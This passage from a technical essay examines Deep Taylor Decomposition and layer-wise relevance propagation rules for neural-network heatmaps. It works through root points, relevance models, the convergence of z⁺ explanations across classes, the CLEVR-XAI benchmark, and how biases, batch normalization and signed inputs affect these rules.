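Sixt and Landgraf print a different search direction, with v_i = 1 + γx_i for positive weights and 1 for the others. This looks like a misplaced bracket. At γ = 0, their version moves all inputs by the same amount, which gives the example neuron relevances of (0.6, 0.3, −0.3) and an inadmissible root at (−0.2, 0.6, 0.1). But they correctly state in a footnote that the root for γ = 0 is the z-rule's. In the chapter by Samek and colleagues, which credits the rule to the 2019 overview, every component of the search direction has x_i as a factor. The formula in Montavon's tutorial gives the same direction as the chapter.

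Both sources also count the bias as an extra input with a constant value of 1, so the bias takes a share of the relevance. At γ = 1, the example inputs would get 0.635 in total and the bias −0.035. The version above leaves the bias out of the denominator, as DTD's general formula does, so the inputs receive exactly 0.6 in total.

#### Can the root become negative?

In the same footnote, Sixt and Landgraf remark that the γ rule can lead to root points outside the domain of nonnegative activations. They write that at γ = 0, the root can become negative for large relevance values. Samek and colleagues, however, state that the root points for the z-, ε- and γ-rules all have positive components.

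The bias decides which of them is right about a single neuron. Let P_j be the total excitation, as before, and let N_j be the total inhibition Σ_i x_i |w_ij⁻|, so that an active neuron has R_j = P_j − N_j + b_j. On the way to the root, the exciting inputs shrink by the fraction

(1 + γ) R_j / ((1 + γ) P_j − N_j)

If the denominator is positive, this fraction is at most 1 exactly when

b_j ≤ N_j · γ / (1 + γ)

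An active neuron with a zero or negative bias always has a positive denominator and meets this condition, so its root has no negative coordinates. This includes the coordinates of the inhibiting inputs, which shrink by a smaller fraction than the others. A large relevance does not change this. At γ = 0 the root is the input multiplied by −b_j / (P_j − N_j), which can be negative only if the bias is positive.

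With a positive bias, the root can have negative components. At a bias of +0.3 and γ = 1, the example neuron's root is (−0.011, −0.1, 0.178). Its total inhibition is 0.4, so γ must be at least 3 for the root to be admissible, and at exactly 3 the root is (0, 0, 0.3). If the bias is above 0.4, no value of γ is large enough. The statement by Samek and colleagues and the footnote therefore both need a condition on the bias. Sixt and Landgraf define a ReLU network without biases, and for a single neuron without a bias, the root at γ = 0 is the origin, which is admissible.

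### Does anything single out one rule?

Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the input domain is not a sufficient criterion, because it doesn't lead to a unique root, and that "no principled way to pick the roots and rules exists". They contrast DTD with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four particular axioms, and DTD has no comparable result.

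They also point out that Taylor's theorem doesn't require a root. Any point on the active side of the boundary would work, and the ε-rule in effect uses one. Samek and colleagues interpret the ε-rule as an expansion at δ·x, with δ = ε / (x_j + ε), where a neuron without a bias still outputs the fraction δ of its original value. The example neuron outputs 0.7 without its bias, so at ε = 0.1, δ is 0.125 and the inputs share 0.6125 of the 0.7.

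The limits on relevance confirm the first half of Sixt and Landgraf's conclusion. Whether the second half follows depends on which other criteria one accepts.

Positivity excludes the z-rule and the γ rule for every finite γ, at least when an active inhibiting input is present. It does not exclude the nearest root or any of the many other divisions within the limits. DTD's developers do not always insist on positivity. Samek and colleagues, who include Montavon and Müller, list a meaningful sign among the properties they want from an explanation. In their example of a classifier for urban scenes, trees should get negative relevance because they contradict the class. By that standard, the z-rule's −0.343 for the third input is an advantage.

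Requiring a closed formula and little computation rules out the exact nearest root, although the capped formula is simple once λ is known. Both requirements are good reasons to use a rule on a large network, but they don't show that the rule's shares are right. They also don't give a reason to choose between z⁺ and z^B, since both take little computation.

There is a better argument for z^B than any of these. Suppose a rule for the box must meet two requirements:

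- It finds an admissible root for every active neuron that has one, whatever the neuron's bias.
- The shares it assigns depend on the inputs, the weights and the bounds, but not on the bias.

For any given inputs and weights, we can choose the bias so that the pre-activation at the worst corner is zero. That corner is then the neuron's only admissible root, apart from changes to inputs with zero weight, so each relevance must equal q_ij. The shares are therefore q_ij / Σ_i′ q_i′j for this bias, and for every other bias too, because they don't depend on the bias. This gives the z^B rule without assuming positivity.

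One can reject the second requirement, since the nearest root violates it. With that root, the example neuron's shares are equal at a bias of −0.1 but proportional to (0.2, 0.9, 0.6) at +1. The first requirement is also stricter than the DTD paper's, because that paper allows only zero or negative biases. With such biases, the z and z⁺ rules also always find an admissible root in the box from 0 to 1, so z^B is no longer the only candidate. But trained networks often have positive biases, so it seems reasonable to want a rule that handles them whenever a root exists.

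The same two requirements don't lead to the z⁺ rule for nonnegative inputs. A neuron with an inhibiting input has a root however large its bias is, because that input can rise without limit. But a search direction that lowers an exciting input would push it below zero before reaching a root if the bias were large enough. A positive rule that always used an admissible root would therefore produce a very odd heatmap, with all the relevance on the inhibiting inputs.

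Deriving z⁺ requires deciding beforehand that the inhibiting inputs stay fixed. This is sensible in hidden layers, where zero often means that a feature is absent. Lowering an exciting input then removes something the neuron responded to, whereas raising an inhibiting input adds something that may not be in the image. Montavon and colleagues illustrate a good root point with a picture in which the building is blurred but the trees and sky are unchanged, and z⁺ follows that idea more closely than z^B. With the inhibiting inputs fixed, the argument about the bias applies again. If the bias equals the total inhibition, the neuron switches off only when every exciting input with a nonzero weight is zero, so the shares have to be proportional to x_i w_ij⁺.

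## Carrying the one-layer rules into deep networks

In the one-layer network, each hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation, which provides the formula for the second Taylor expansion. In a deeper network, the sum x_k = Σ_j x_j feeds further neurons, indexed by l, instead of being the output, and its relevance R_k is the relevance those neurons pass down to it.

Suppose three hidden neurons with activations x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1 feed the output neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃). The output is 1, and the z⁺ rule gives the three neurons relevances (R₁, R₂, R₃) = (0.5, 0.5, 0). No neuron's relevance equals its activation, and R₁ depends on x₂ and x₃ as well as on x₁. To divide R₁ among the first neuron's inputs, we need to know how R₁ would change if those inputs changed.

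Montavon and colleagues use the term *relevance model* for a function that predicts a neuron's relevance from the activations below it. They propose two, only one of which requires training. Both have the structure of the one-layer network, so the rules derived for that network can be reused.

### The min-max model

The trained version, the min-max model, predicts R_k with a small network of its own:

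R̂_k = Σ_j y_j, with y_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i v_ij + a_j)

a_j = min(0, Σ_l R_l v_lj + d_j)

Training sets the weights v_ij and v_lj and the constants d_j to minimize the average squared difference between R̂_k and R_k. The term a_j acts as the bias of unit j, and the minimum keeps it at or below zero. If the relevances R_l from above don't fit the feature that unit j detects, a_j becomes strongly negative and the unit stays off.

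With a_j held constant, this has the same form as the one-layer network. Each unit gets relevance R_j = y_j, and any of the three rules can divide it among the inputs, with v_ij in place of w_ij.

The relevances add up to the prediction R̂_k, so any error in the prediction becomes an error in the total. If R_k is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.47, 0.03 of the relevance is lost. The model also learns its own weights instead of using the network's. When two inputs are strongly correlated, it can predict the relevance well from either, so it may assign relevance to an input that the network hardly uses. Holding a_j constant is an approximation, because a_j depends on the upper relevances R_l, which depend on the inputs x_i. Montavon and colleagues describe this dependence as weak.

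Cost is the main obstacle for large networks, which would need a trained relevance model for every neuron.

### The training-free model

The second model works out R_k from the rule that produced it. If the layer above used the z⁺ rule, then

R_k = Σ_l (x_k w_kl⁺ / Σ_k′ x_k′ w_k′l⁺) · R_l

Every term contains x_k, so we can take it outside the sum:

R_k = x_k · c_k, with c_k = Σ_l w_kl⁺ R_l / Σ_k′ x_k′ w_k′l⁺

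The factor c_k is the relevance per unit of activation. In the three-neuron example, c₁ = 0.5 and c₃ = 0. The training-free model treats c_k as a constant, although both R_l and the denominators contain activations.

With a constant factor, the one-layer derivation goes through almost unchanged. Since x_k = Σ_j x_j, the relevance is R_k = c_k · Σ_j x_j. The only admissible root again has every x_j at zero, so neuron j receives R_j = c_k x_j. Written out in terms of the inputs, this is

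R_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i (c_k w_ij) + c_k b_j)

This is a ReLU neuron whose weights and bias have been multiplied by c_k. Because c_k is positive, the bias keeps its sign and the roots stay where they were. c_k also cancels from the numerator and denominator of the general direction formula, so a program can apply the one-layer rules to any layer without calculating c_k.

Many networks pool neurons by taking the largest activation instead of the sum. Montavon and colleagues cover this case with a second factor, the ratio of the pooled value to the sum. If two neurons output 3 and 1, max-pooling returns 3 and the ratio is 3/4. Multiplying both activations by the same number, or swapping them, leaves the ratio unchanged, but setting either one to zero raises it to 1. The model treats this ratio as constant too. It divides R_k in proportion to the activations, so if R_k is 3, the two neurons get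 2.25 and 0.75, even though only the larger one determined the pooled value.

### Why the upper layers need the z⁺ rule

The derivation depends on R_k being zero whenever x_k is zero, since otherwise a root of the neuron isn't a root of its relevance. The w² rule doesn't meet this condition. In the three-neuron example, all the squared weights are 1, so the rule gives each neuron a third of the output. At activations (0, 2, 1), the output is still 1, and the first neuron would get 1/3 even though its activation is zero. The z^B rule has the same problem with inhibiting neurons, which get the most relevance when their activation is zero.

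Montavon and colleagues therefore use z⁺ in every layer except the first. The first layer can use the w² or z^B rule because a pixel's relevance doesn't have to be divided any further, so it needs no factor of x_i.

This argument doesn't apply only to the z⁺ rule. The z-rule and the γ rule also have the activation as a factor, so one can write their relevances as x_k · c_k. But their denominators can come close to zero, which makes c_k very large, and c_k can also be negative. The z⁺ rule avoids both problems and keeps all relevances positive.

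### When the factor is not constant

In the three-neuron example, we can write R₁ as an exact function of the activations:

R₁ = x₁ · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃) / (x₁ + x₂)

Keep x₂ and x₃ at 1 and lower x₁ toward its root at zero. Then c₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + 1), so the supposedly constant factor falls from 0.5 to 0:

| x₁ | c₁ | Actual R₁ | R₁ if c₁ stayed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
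| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The actual relevance is x₁² / (x₁ + 1), a curve that is flat at x₁ = 0. A first-order Taylor expansion at that root multiplies a slope of zero by a displacement of 1, so it assigns x₁ no relevance and leaves all of the 0.5 in the higher-order terms. The inputs of the first neuron would also get no relevance, because their slopes have the same zero as a factor.

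The training-free model assigns the full 0.5 because it replaces the curve with a straight line from the root to the actual point. This line matches the function at both ends, so relevance is conserved however much the function curves in between. A Taylor expansion would use the tangent at the root instead. For a single ReLU neuron the two lines are the same, so the one-layer derivation is exact.

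### Does a large number of neurons help?

Montavon and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing that c_k depends mainly on the relevance found in higher layers and only weakly on the activations being expanded. The formula gives this some support, because each denominator sums many activations, which dilutes the effect of any one neuron.

Suppose 100 exciting neurons, each with activation 1, feed an output neuron that also receives an inhibition of 50. The output is 50, and each exciting neuron has c_k = 0.5. Switching off one of them changes its factor to 49/99. An expansion at its root would give that neuron 0.495 instead of 0.5, an error of 1 percent.

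Dilution works only if there are many neurons and the output is large compared with what one neuron contributes. If the inhibition is 99, the output is 1 and c_k is 0.01. Switching off one exciting neuron brings both to zero, so the expansion assigns nothing, just as in the three-neuron example.

There is a more general difficulty. The root search changes the neuron's inputs, and other neurons usually share them. Suppose all 100 exciting neurons copy the same input a, and the inhibition is 50 times another input b. With a = b = 1, the output is again 50. The z⁺ search for any one of the neurons lowers a to zero, which lowers all the others as well. The output reaches zero when a is still 0.5, so c_k has fallen from 0.5 to 0 before the search is half over. As long as the output is positive, the relevance of each exciting neuron is

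R_k = a · (100a − 50b) / (100a) = a − b/2

So R_k depends on b, although the neuron itself does not. Whether this affects the explanation depends on the rule used for the inputs:

| Rule for the inputs | Relevances of (a, b) with c_k constant | Relevances of (a, b) from a − b/2 |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| w² | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0.1) |

The z⁺ relevances happen to be correct here, even though the factor was far from constant.

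In convolutional networks, neurons at the same position share all their inputs and neighboring neurons share many, so a root search normally changes many activations together. This is harmless if they all change in the same proportion and the network has no biases, because R_l and the denominators then change in that proportion too and c_k stays the same. But the z⁺ search keeps some inputs fixed while it lowers others, so the activations generally change in different proportions.

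### The first results on deep networks

Montavon and colleagues tested both models on the same digit-detection task as before. The new network had two detection layers of 400 neurons each. It summed the first layer's activations in groups of four, then summed all of the second layer's activations to give the output. Both models used the z^B rule to pass relevance back to the pixels.

Sensitivity analysis and a single Taylor expansion of the whole network gave noisy, incomplete heatmaps. The two DTD models, training-free and min-max, gave complete heatmaps of similar quality that resembled those from the one-layer network. The training-free relevances summed exactly to the output and the min-max relevances nearly did, as the formulas imply.

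They then applied the training-free model to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two classifiers trained on ImageNet, without retraining either network. They used z^B in the first layer and z⁺ above it, with workarounds for positive biases and normalization layers. The heatmaps highlighted the dorsal fin of a shark, the flame above some matches and the wheels of a motorbike, with little relevance on distracting structure such as the grass behind the motorbike. When an image contained two frogs, both received relevance. A significant amount of relevance went to the background for sheep against a background of the same color and for a scooter in a busy street.

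These results were promising in 2015, but they rested on a small set of example images judged by eye. Montavon and colleagues also considered it a strength that the two classifiers produced very similar heatmaps. Later work suggests a less welcome possibility, that the heatmaps were similar because they depend very little on a network's upper layers.

### Root points and linear regions

Sixt and Landgraf examine the repeated use of Taylor's theorem, layer by layer. They prove that the root and the input must still lie in the same linear region. Any root used for the relevances at a given layer must lie in the linear region of the rest of the network, from that layer up to the explained output.

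With the shared inputs a and b, the output neuron switches off at a = 0.5, so the linear region ends there. The training-free model assumes a root at a = 0, which is outside that region, and has no check for this.

The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, so each one may be tiny. A root in the same region as the input would then be very close to the input, and such a root may not exist. This undermines one reason for developing DTD, that the nearest root of a whole network is often too similar to the input to explain anything.

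#### Roots that stay fixed

The outcome also depends on whether the root moves when the input changes slightly. If the roots in all layers stay fixed, Sixt and Landgraf show that the relevance of input i is

R_i(x) = R_i(x̃) + (∂f/∂x_i) · (x_i − x̃_i)

where f is the whole network's output. With a root at the origin and no relevance there, this is *gradient times input*, a simple older method that multiplies each input by the network's slope. In the three-neuron example it gives (1, 1, −1).

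Choosing a single fixed root for each linear region would save a lot of searching, but the explanation would be only as stable as the gradient. Montavon and colleagues wanted to improve on the gradient because it is noisy in deep networks.

#### Roots that move with the input

The roots of the z⁺ rule do move. In the three-neuron example with x₂ = x₃ = 1, the first coordinate of the root is x̃₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + 1), and R₁ = x₁ − x̃₁. The slope of R₁ therefore includes the slope of the root:

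∂R₁/∂x₁ = 1 − ∂x̃₁/∂x₁ = 1 − 1 / (x₁ + 1)²

At x₁ = 0 the root moves exactly as fast as the input and the slope is zero, so the Taylor expansion assigned nothing, even though the output has the same gradient everywhere between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1. A root in the right linear region is therefore not enough to make the expansion exact if the root in the layer above moves.

DTD doesn't specify how a root should move, and this leaves a great deal of freedom. The four choices below all put the first coordinate of the root at 0.5 when x₁ = 1, and the other coordinates can be adjusted to keep the point a root:

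| First coordinate of the root | R₁ at x₁ = 1 | Slope of R₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2x₁ − 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

They give the hidden neuron the same relevance. But the expansion in the layer below multiplies by the slope, so the first neuron's inputs could receive positive relevance, negative relevance or none. Treating c₁ as constant amounts to the second choice. These differences would cancel in the total if all the neurons in a layer shared one root, but DTD uses a separate root for each.

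Sixt and Landgraf conclude that input-dependent roots can justify any explanation. For a single neuron, the input domain limits how much relevance each input can get, but DTD does not limit how quickly a root may change with the input.

Once someone has chosen the rules, they determine the heatmap that DTD software returns. But if a Taylor expansion could justify any other heatmap equally well, that justification is not a reason to trust this one.

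A smooth activation function would remove the boundaries between linear regions. Sixt and Landgraf found that each layer would then add another order of derivative, so a ten-layer network would involve tenth derivatives, whose behavior is unclear.

### How often the roots leave the region

Sixt and Landgraf tested whether this happens in practice by building a network with three ReLU layers, ten inputs and ten neurons per layer. The weights were random, and the biases were zero or negative, as the DTD paper recommends. They took 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, calculated the root points explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

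If every root were in the right region, the gradients would always match. For the γ rule with γ = 1, they matched for only 38.70 percent of the roots. The rates for the z-, w² and z⁺ rules were also below 100 percent. For 13.85 percent of the γ-rule roots, the network output was exactly the same as for the original input, so the difference between the root and the input can't explain that output.

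The test is lenient in that two points can have the same gradient and still lie in different regions. It may also be too strict for exact roots. An exact root lies on the boundary where its neuron switches off, so the result can depend on which side the gradient is taken from.

Sixt and Landgraf didn't train the network, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The percentages therefore don't measure how often the roots of a trained image classifier leave the region. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because these have more regions, which seems likely.

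### How a chain of positive rules loses the class

If a classifier scores "cat" and "dog" about equally for a photograph, one would like a different heatmap for each answer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that the z⁺ rule gives almost the same heatmap for both.

This happens because of the matrices that the rule multiplies together. Each layer has a matrix Z whose entry in row i and column j is the share of neuron j's relevance that input i receives. Propagating relevance through the layer means multiplying it by Z. The z⁺ rule is positive and conservative, so all entries of Z are at least zero and each column sums to 1.

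Now multiply the matrices of several layers. Each column of the product is a weighted average of the columns one layer further down, and repeated averaging makes the columns more and more alike. For example, suppose two classes start with all their relevance on different output neurons, and in every layer the first neuron above passes 70 percent of its relevance to the first neuron below, while the second neuron above passes it 40 percent:

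| Layers passed | First neuron's share for class A | First neuron's share for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 0.575 | 0.567 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 30 percent of its previous size. In the limit, all columns of the product are identical, so the product is a *rank-1 matrix*, meaning that its columns are all multiples of a single vector. The relevances at the top then affect only the overall strength of the pattern at the bottom, and programs usually remove that difference too by rescaling heatmaps before displaying them.

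Sixt and colleagues prove that such a product converges to a rank-1 matrix if its factors are nonnegative matrices that approach a limit with no zero columns and no two perpendicular columns. The second condition excludes pairs of neurons that share no inputs, because their relevances never mix. In convolutional layers, distant positions mix slowly, so convergence may be only local.

The w² and z^B rules also have nonnegative shares that sum to 1, so using either in the first layer doesn't help. A consistent rule can only preserve or reduce the difference between two heatmaps rescaled to the same total, so consistency contributes directly to the loss of class information. The top-down factor c_k was supposed to carry information from the upper layers, but after enough z⁺ layers, its values for two classes differ only by a common multiple.

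The pattern still depends on the image, because the activations determine the shares in each matrix. A z⁺ heatmap can therefore closely follow a cat's outline while containing almost no information about why the network classified the image as "cat".

#### Tests on image classifiers

A theorem about infinitely many layers doesn't show that 16 are enough, so Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, using 200 ImageNet images. They first compared heatmaps for the correct class with heatmaps for a random class. On a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images, the converging methods, including z⁺, scored very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

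They also replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer. The network could then no longer classify images, but the heatmaps of the converging methods stayed nearly the same even after some of the convolutional layers had been randomized.

In a third test, they twice replaced the relevances in an upper layer with random numbers and compared the directions of the two resulting relevance vectors further down the network. Even in a small six-layer network, the median cosine similarity under the z⁺ rule was within a millionth of 1.

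Negative relevance seems to help prevent convergence. The z-rule, whose shares can be negative, did not converge. Neither did DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. But allowing some negative relevance isn't always enough, since the αβ-rule still converged at its common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With larger values it did not converge, but the heatmaps were rather noisy.

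A popular compromise uses the z-rule in the final, fully connected layers and an αβ-rule in the convolutional ones. With this compromise, the heatmaps on VGG-16 responded to randomized weights, but mostly by becoming stronger or weaker in whole areas of the image, while the details within each area stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the compromise didn't solve the problem.

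Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed partly because the standard test images contain a single object class, so nobody needs a second heatmap to compare. They also suggest that when a heatmap looks strange, it is easy to blame the network.

### Questions about colored shapes

The strongest evidence for the DTD rules comes from a benchmark with known answers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 simple objects and questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For the 39,761 simple questions, a single object determines the answer, so a good heatmap should put most of its relevance on that object.

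They trained a network that combines a convolutional image encoder with an encoding of the question. It answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly. They then compared ten explanation methods by the share of relevance that fell on the right object:

| Method | Average share on the target object |
|---|---|
| z⁺ in hidden layers, z^B at the pixels | 0.85 |
| z⁺ in all layers | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
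| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image. Guided backpropagation is a gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. Among the combinations of LRP rules, the one DTD recommends scored best, though in some cases it only slightly beat versions with the ε-rule in the upper layers. The first two rows show that the z^B rule raised the score by 0.05, a benefit that is rarely measured.

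The scores are somewhat inflated because Arras and colleagues chose the best variant of every method on the benchmark itself, including the way of combining the three color channels. For this measure, the best ways of combining the channels squared the relevances. Squaring gives large values more weight, so 0.85 isn't the share of the original, conserved relevance. But all ten methods had the same advantage, so the ranking is still informative.

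In the version published in 2022, which Sixt and Landgraf quote, Arras and colleagues suggest that the convergence may matter mainly in networks with very many layers, which could explain how a rule that loses class information finds the right object so reliably. In their preprint, they also respond more generally to such criticism, arguing that similar heatmaps for different classes shouldn't be surprising, because an image classifier detects the same features whatever class one asks about and only the last layer combines them differently. They add that tests with randomized weights are run on a different network from the one people want to explain.

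In response, Sixt and Landgraf ran a test that does not alter the network. They trained the same kind of network to 93.47 percent accuracy and made 1,000 comparisons of heatmaps under the z⁺ setting of the αβ-rule. For each image, they explained the correct answer, then a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and then the correct answer to a different question. The relevance moved to other objects when they changed the question, but did not visibly change when they changed only the answer.

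The architecture explains both results. The network joins the encoded question to every pair of positions in the image encoder's output, so the question affects the activations in all the later layers. Those activations determine the z⁺ shares, which can then direct relevance to the right object. The choice of answer enters only at the top, and the chain of z⁺ layers then erases it. The benchmark varies the question but not the explained answer, so it couldn't have detected this failure.

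If the question is about the shape of the cyan object, the heatmaps could reasonably have stayed on that object, because the evidence for and against "cube" is all there. But one would expect some change within the object, for example at the edges and corners that distinguish a cube from a sphere. Sixt and Landgraf also warn that if someone retrained only the final layers for a new task, the heatmaps would stay the same and could not explain the new model.

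So a z⁺ heatmap can be good evidence of which part of an image a network uses but poor evidence of why it gave one answer over another. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that heatmaps from the wider family of methods that modify backpropagation represent the input information used in a decision, and that people are wrong to read them as scores for the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still lists failed sanity checks as a common result of modified backpropagation rules, although its example is guided backpropagation, not LRP.

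## Biases, normalization and signed activations in real networks

The DTD derivations assume that biases are never positive and that every neuron above the first layer receives nonnegative inputs. Few trained networks meet both conditions, so practitioners have to adapt the rules.

### Positive biases as extra neurons

CaffeNet and GoogleNet both have positive biases. Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that receives its own relevance, by adding max(0, b_j) to the denominators of the z⁺ and z^B rules. The w² rule doesn't need this change because it finds a root whatever the bias is.

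With a bias of +0.5, the example neuron outputs 1.2. The z⁺ denominator becomes 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.6, so the inputs receive relevances of (0.15, 0.675, 0) and the bias receives 0.375. The inputs' relevances add up to 0.825, not 1.2, so the rule is conservative only if we count the bias.

The bias is now an input with value 1 and weight 0.5, and it shrinks along with the exciting inputs to reach the root. The root is (0.025, 0.225, 0.4), with the bias input at 0.25. None of these numbers is negative, whereas the ordinary z⁺ root had two negative coordinates. But the bias input is always 1, so 0.25 is just as impossible as a negative activation.

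*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a version of LRP for transformers, mentions two other ways to handle the bias that keep all the relevance on the inputs. One leaves the bias out, and the other divides its share equally among the inputs. One could also expand the neuron at the endpoint of the z⁺ search, (0, 0, 0.4), where it still outputs 0.1, and leave only that 0.1 unassigned.

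| Treatment of the bias | Relevances of the inputs | Left with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Extra neuron | (0.15, 0.675, 0) | 0.375 |
| Left out of the formula | (0.218, 0.982, 0) | 0 |
| Its share divided equally | (0.275, 0.8, 0.125) | 0 |
| Expansion at the endpoint | (0.2, 0.9, 0) | 0.1 |

The second and third options give the first input more than its limit of 0.2, so no admissible root produces them. The fourth option stays within the limits and loses the least relevance. The extra neuron receives almost four times as much relevance as the inputs leave unexplained.

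The bias absorbs relevance even when the ordinary z⁺ root is admissible. For example, a bias of +0.3 absorbs 0.214 of the output of 1.0.

For the z^B rule, the repair has a worse side effect, which is that the total relevance of the pixels depends on how the program encodes them. Normalizing the pixels changed the example neuron's bias from −0.1 to +0.87 without changing the function it computes or its z^B relevances. With the repair, the bias receives no relevance before normalization, but after it receives 0.203 of the output of 0.6.

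These losses can accumulate across layers. In the example neuron, a bias of +0.5 absorbed 31 percent of the relevance, and if ten layers in a row each lost that much, only about 2 percent would reach the pixels. The pattern of the heatmap can also change, because neurons with large positive biases pass on a smaller fraction of their relevance than the others.

### Folding batch normalization into the weights

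Batch normalization is a layer that standardizes a neuron's pre-activation during training, using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift d. Once training is over, the mean m and the standard deviation s are fixed numbers, so the layer computes

g · (z − m)/s + d

where z = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j. This is linear in z, so a neuron with new weights and a new bias can do the same job alone:

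w_ij′ = (g/s) · w_ij and b_j′ = (g/s) · (b_j − m) + d

Suppose the example neuron's pre-activation has a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with g = 1 and d = 0. Folding gives weights (4, 2, −2) and a bias of 2 · (−0.1 + 0.3) = +0.4, so the bias changes from negative to positive.

To keep the folded bias at or below zero, one would have to constrain it directly, because constraining the original bias b_j during training is not enough. The mean m includes b_j, so b_j cancels in b_j − m, leaving minus the average of Σ_i x_i w_ij. With a positive scale and no shift, the folded bias is positive whenever that average is negative.

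Montavon and colleagues passed relevance straight through the normalization layers of CaffeNet and GoogleNet. Doing this for the batch-normalized example neuron puts the z⁺ root at (0.045, 0.409, 0.4), where the original pre-activation is zero. But after normalization the neuron still outputs 0.6 there, so this point isn't a root of the function the network computes.

Folding the normalization layer into the weights and bypassing it give the same relevances when g is positive and the formula leaves out the bias, because folding then multiplies all the weights by the same positive number, which cancels. Both methods divide the output of 1.8 into (0.327, 1.473, 0). If g is negative, folding turns exciting inputs into inhibiting ones, so bypassing the layer gives relevance to the wrong inputs.

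Zennit folds these layers temporarily while it computes a heatmap. According to its documentation, LRP is not *implementation invariant*, which means that two networks that compute the same function can get different relevances. For example, let h_1 = x_1 + x_2 and h_2 = x_2, and let the output be h_1 − h_2, which always equals x_1. At the input (1, 1), the z⁺ rule gives all the relevance to h_1 and then splits it equally between x_1 and x_2. If we merge the two layers into one with weights (1, 0), x_1 gets all the relevance. Folding puts a network in a standard form but doesn't guarantee that this form has the right roots.

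### Inputs that can be negative

Layer normalization, which standardizes the features within one example, produces negative values because it subtracts their mean. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, returns values as low as about −0.17 for negative pre-activations. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can carry these negative values forward through many layers.

The proof for the z⁺ rule depends on x_i w_ij⁻ never being positive. If the example neuron's third input changes from 0.4 to −0.4, its product with the weight of −1 becomes +0.4, and the neuron outputs 1.4. At the z⁺ endpoint, (0, 0, −0.4), the pre-activation is still positive, at 0.3, so the segment contains no root.

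A negative input with a positive weight causes more trouble. At (0.1, −0.2, −0.4), the neuron outputs 0.3, but the z⁺ denominator is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the relevances are undefined. At (0.1, −0.15, −0.4), the output is 0.35 and the denominator is 0.05, which gives relevances of (1.4, −1.05, 0). These sum to the output, but one is negative, and small changes in the input can change them greatly because the denominator is close to zero.

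The proof works again if we sort the inputs by the sign of their contribution x_i w_ij instead of the sign of their weight. Shrink every input with a positive contribution toward zero and leave the others where they are:

v_i = x_i if x_i w_ij > 0, and v_i = 0 otherwise

At the endpoint, only contributions of at most zero remain, so the pre-activation is Σ_i (x_i w_ij)⁻ + b_j. If b_j ≤ 0, the neuron is off there and the segment contains a root. The general direction formula then gives

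R_i = Σ_j ((x_i w_ij)⁺ / Σ_i′ (x_i′ w_i′j)⁺) · R_j

Every share is nonnegative. When the biases are zero or negative, a zero denominator means that no input contributes positively and the neuron outputs zero, so the rule is consistent for any real inputs. It is the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, without the bias term, and it reduces to the z⁺ rule when the inputs are nonnegative.

| Inputs | Output | Rule split by weight | Rule split by contribution | Root of the second rule |
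|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9, −0.4) | 1.4 | (0.255, 1.145, 0) | (0.187, 0.84, 0.373) | (0.007, 0.06, −0.027) |
| (0.1, −0.2, −0.4) | 0.3 | undefined | (0.1, 0, 0.2) | (0.05, −0.2, −0.2) |

If activations can be any real number, DTD gives the w² rule rather than a split by contribution. However, w² can't be repeated through many layers because it assigns relevance to inputs of zero. Splitting by contribution treats zero as the neutral value, which is natural for a ReLU neuron that is off but less so after layer normalization, where zero is the average of the features, apart from a learned shift.

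The repair also doesn't cover neurons whose output is negative. Suppose a linear unit without a ReLU adds contributions of +0.2 and −0.7 to give −0.5, and the layer above assigns it positive relevance because the weight connecting them is negative. The rule would give all this relevance to the input that contributed +0.2, even though that input made the unit less negative and so reduced its contribution to the layer above. To bring the unit to zero, one should shrink the −0.7 contribution instead.

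Sums of signed numbers cause a similar problem. In the one-layer network, the output's only admissible root was the point where every x_j is zero, because nonnegative numbers can't cancel. If a skip connection adds 3 and −2 to get 1, the sum function has infinitely many roots, such as (2, −2) and (3, −3). Dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion to the two inputs gives 3 and −2, which are both larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided.

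### Taylor expansions in transformers

A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector. For each token, its attention layers compute a weighted average of vectors derived from other tokens. The softmax function turns a list of scores into these weights, which are positive and sum to one.

Achtibat and colleagues place their rules for these operations within the DTD framework, but they no longer require a root. They expand a function f at a reference point x̃ and sort the terms into those that multiply an input and everything else:

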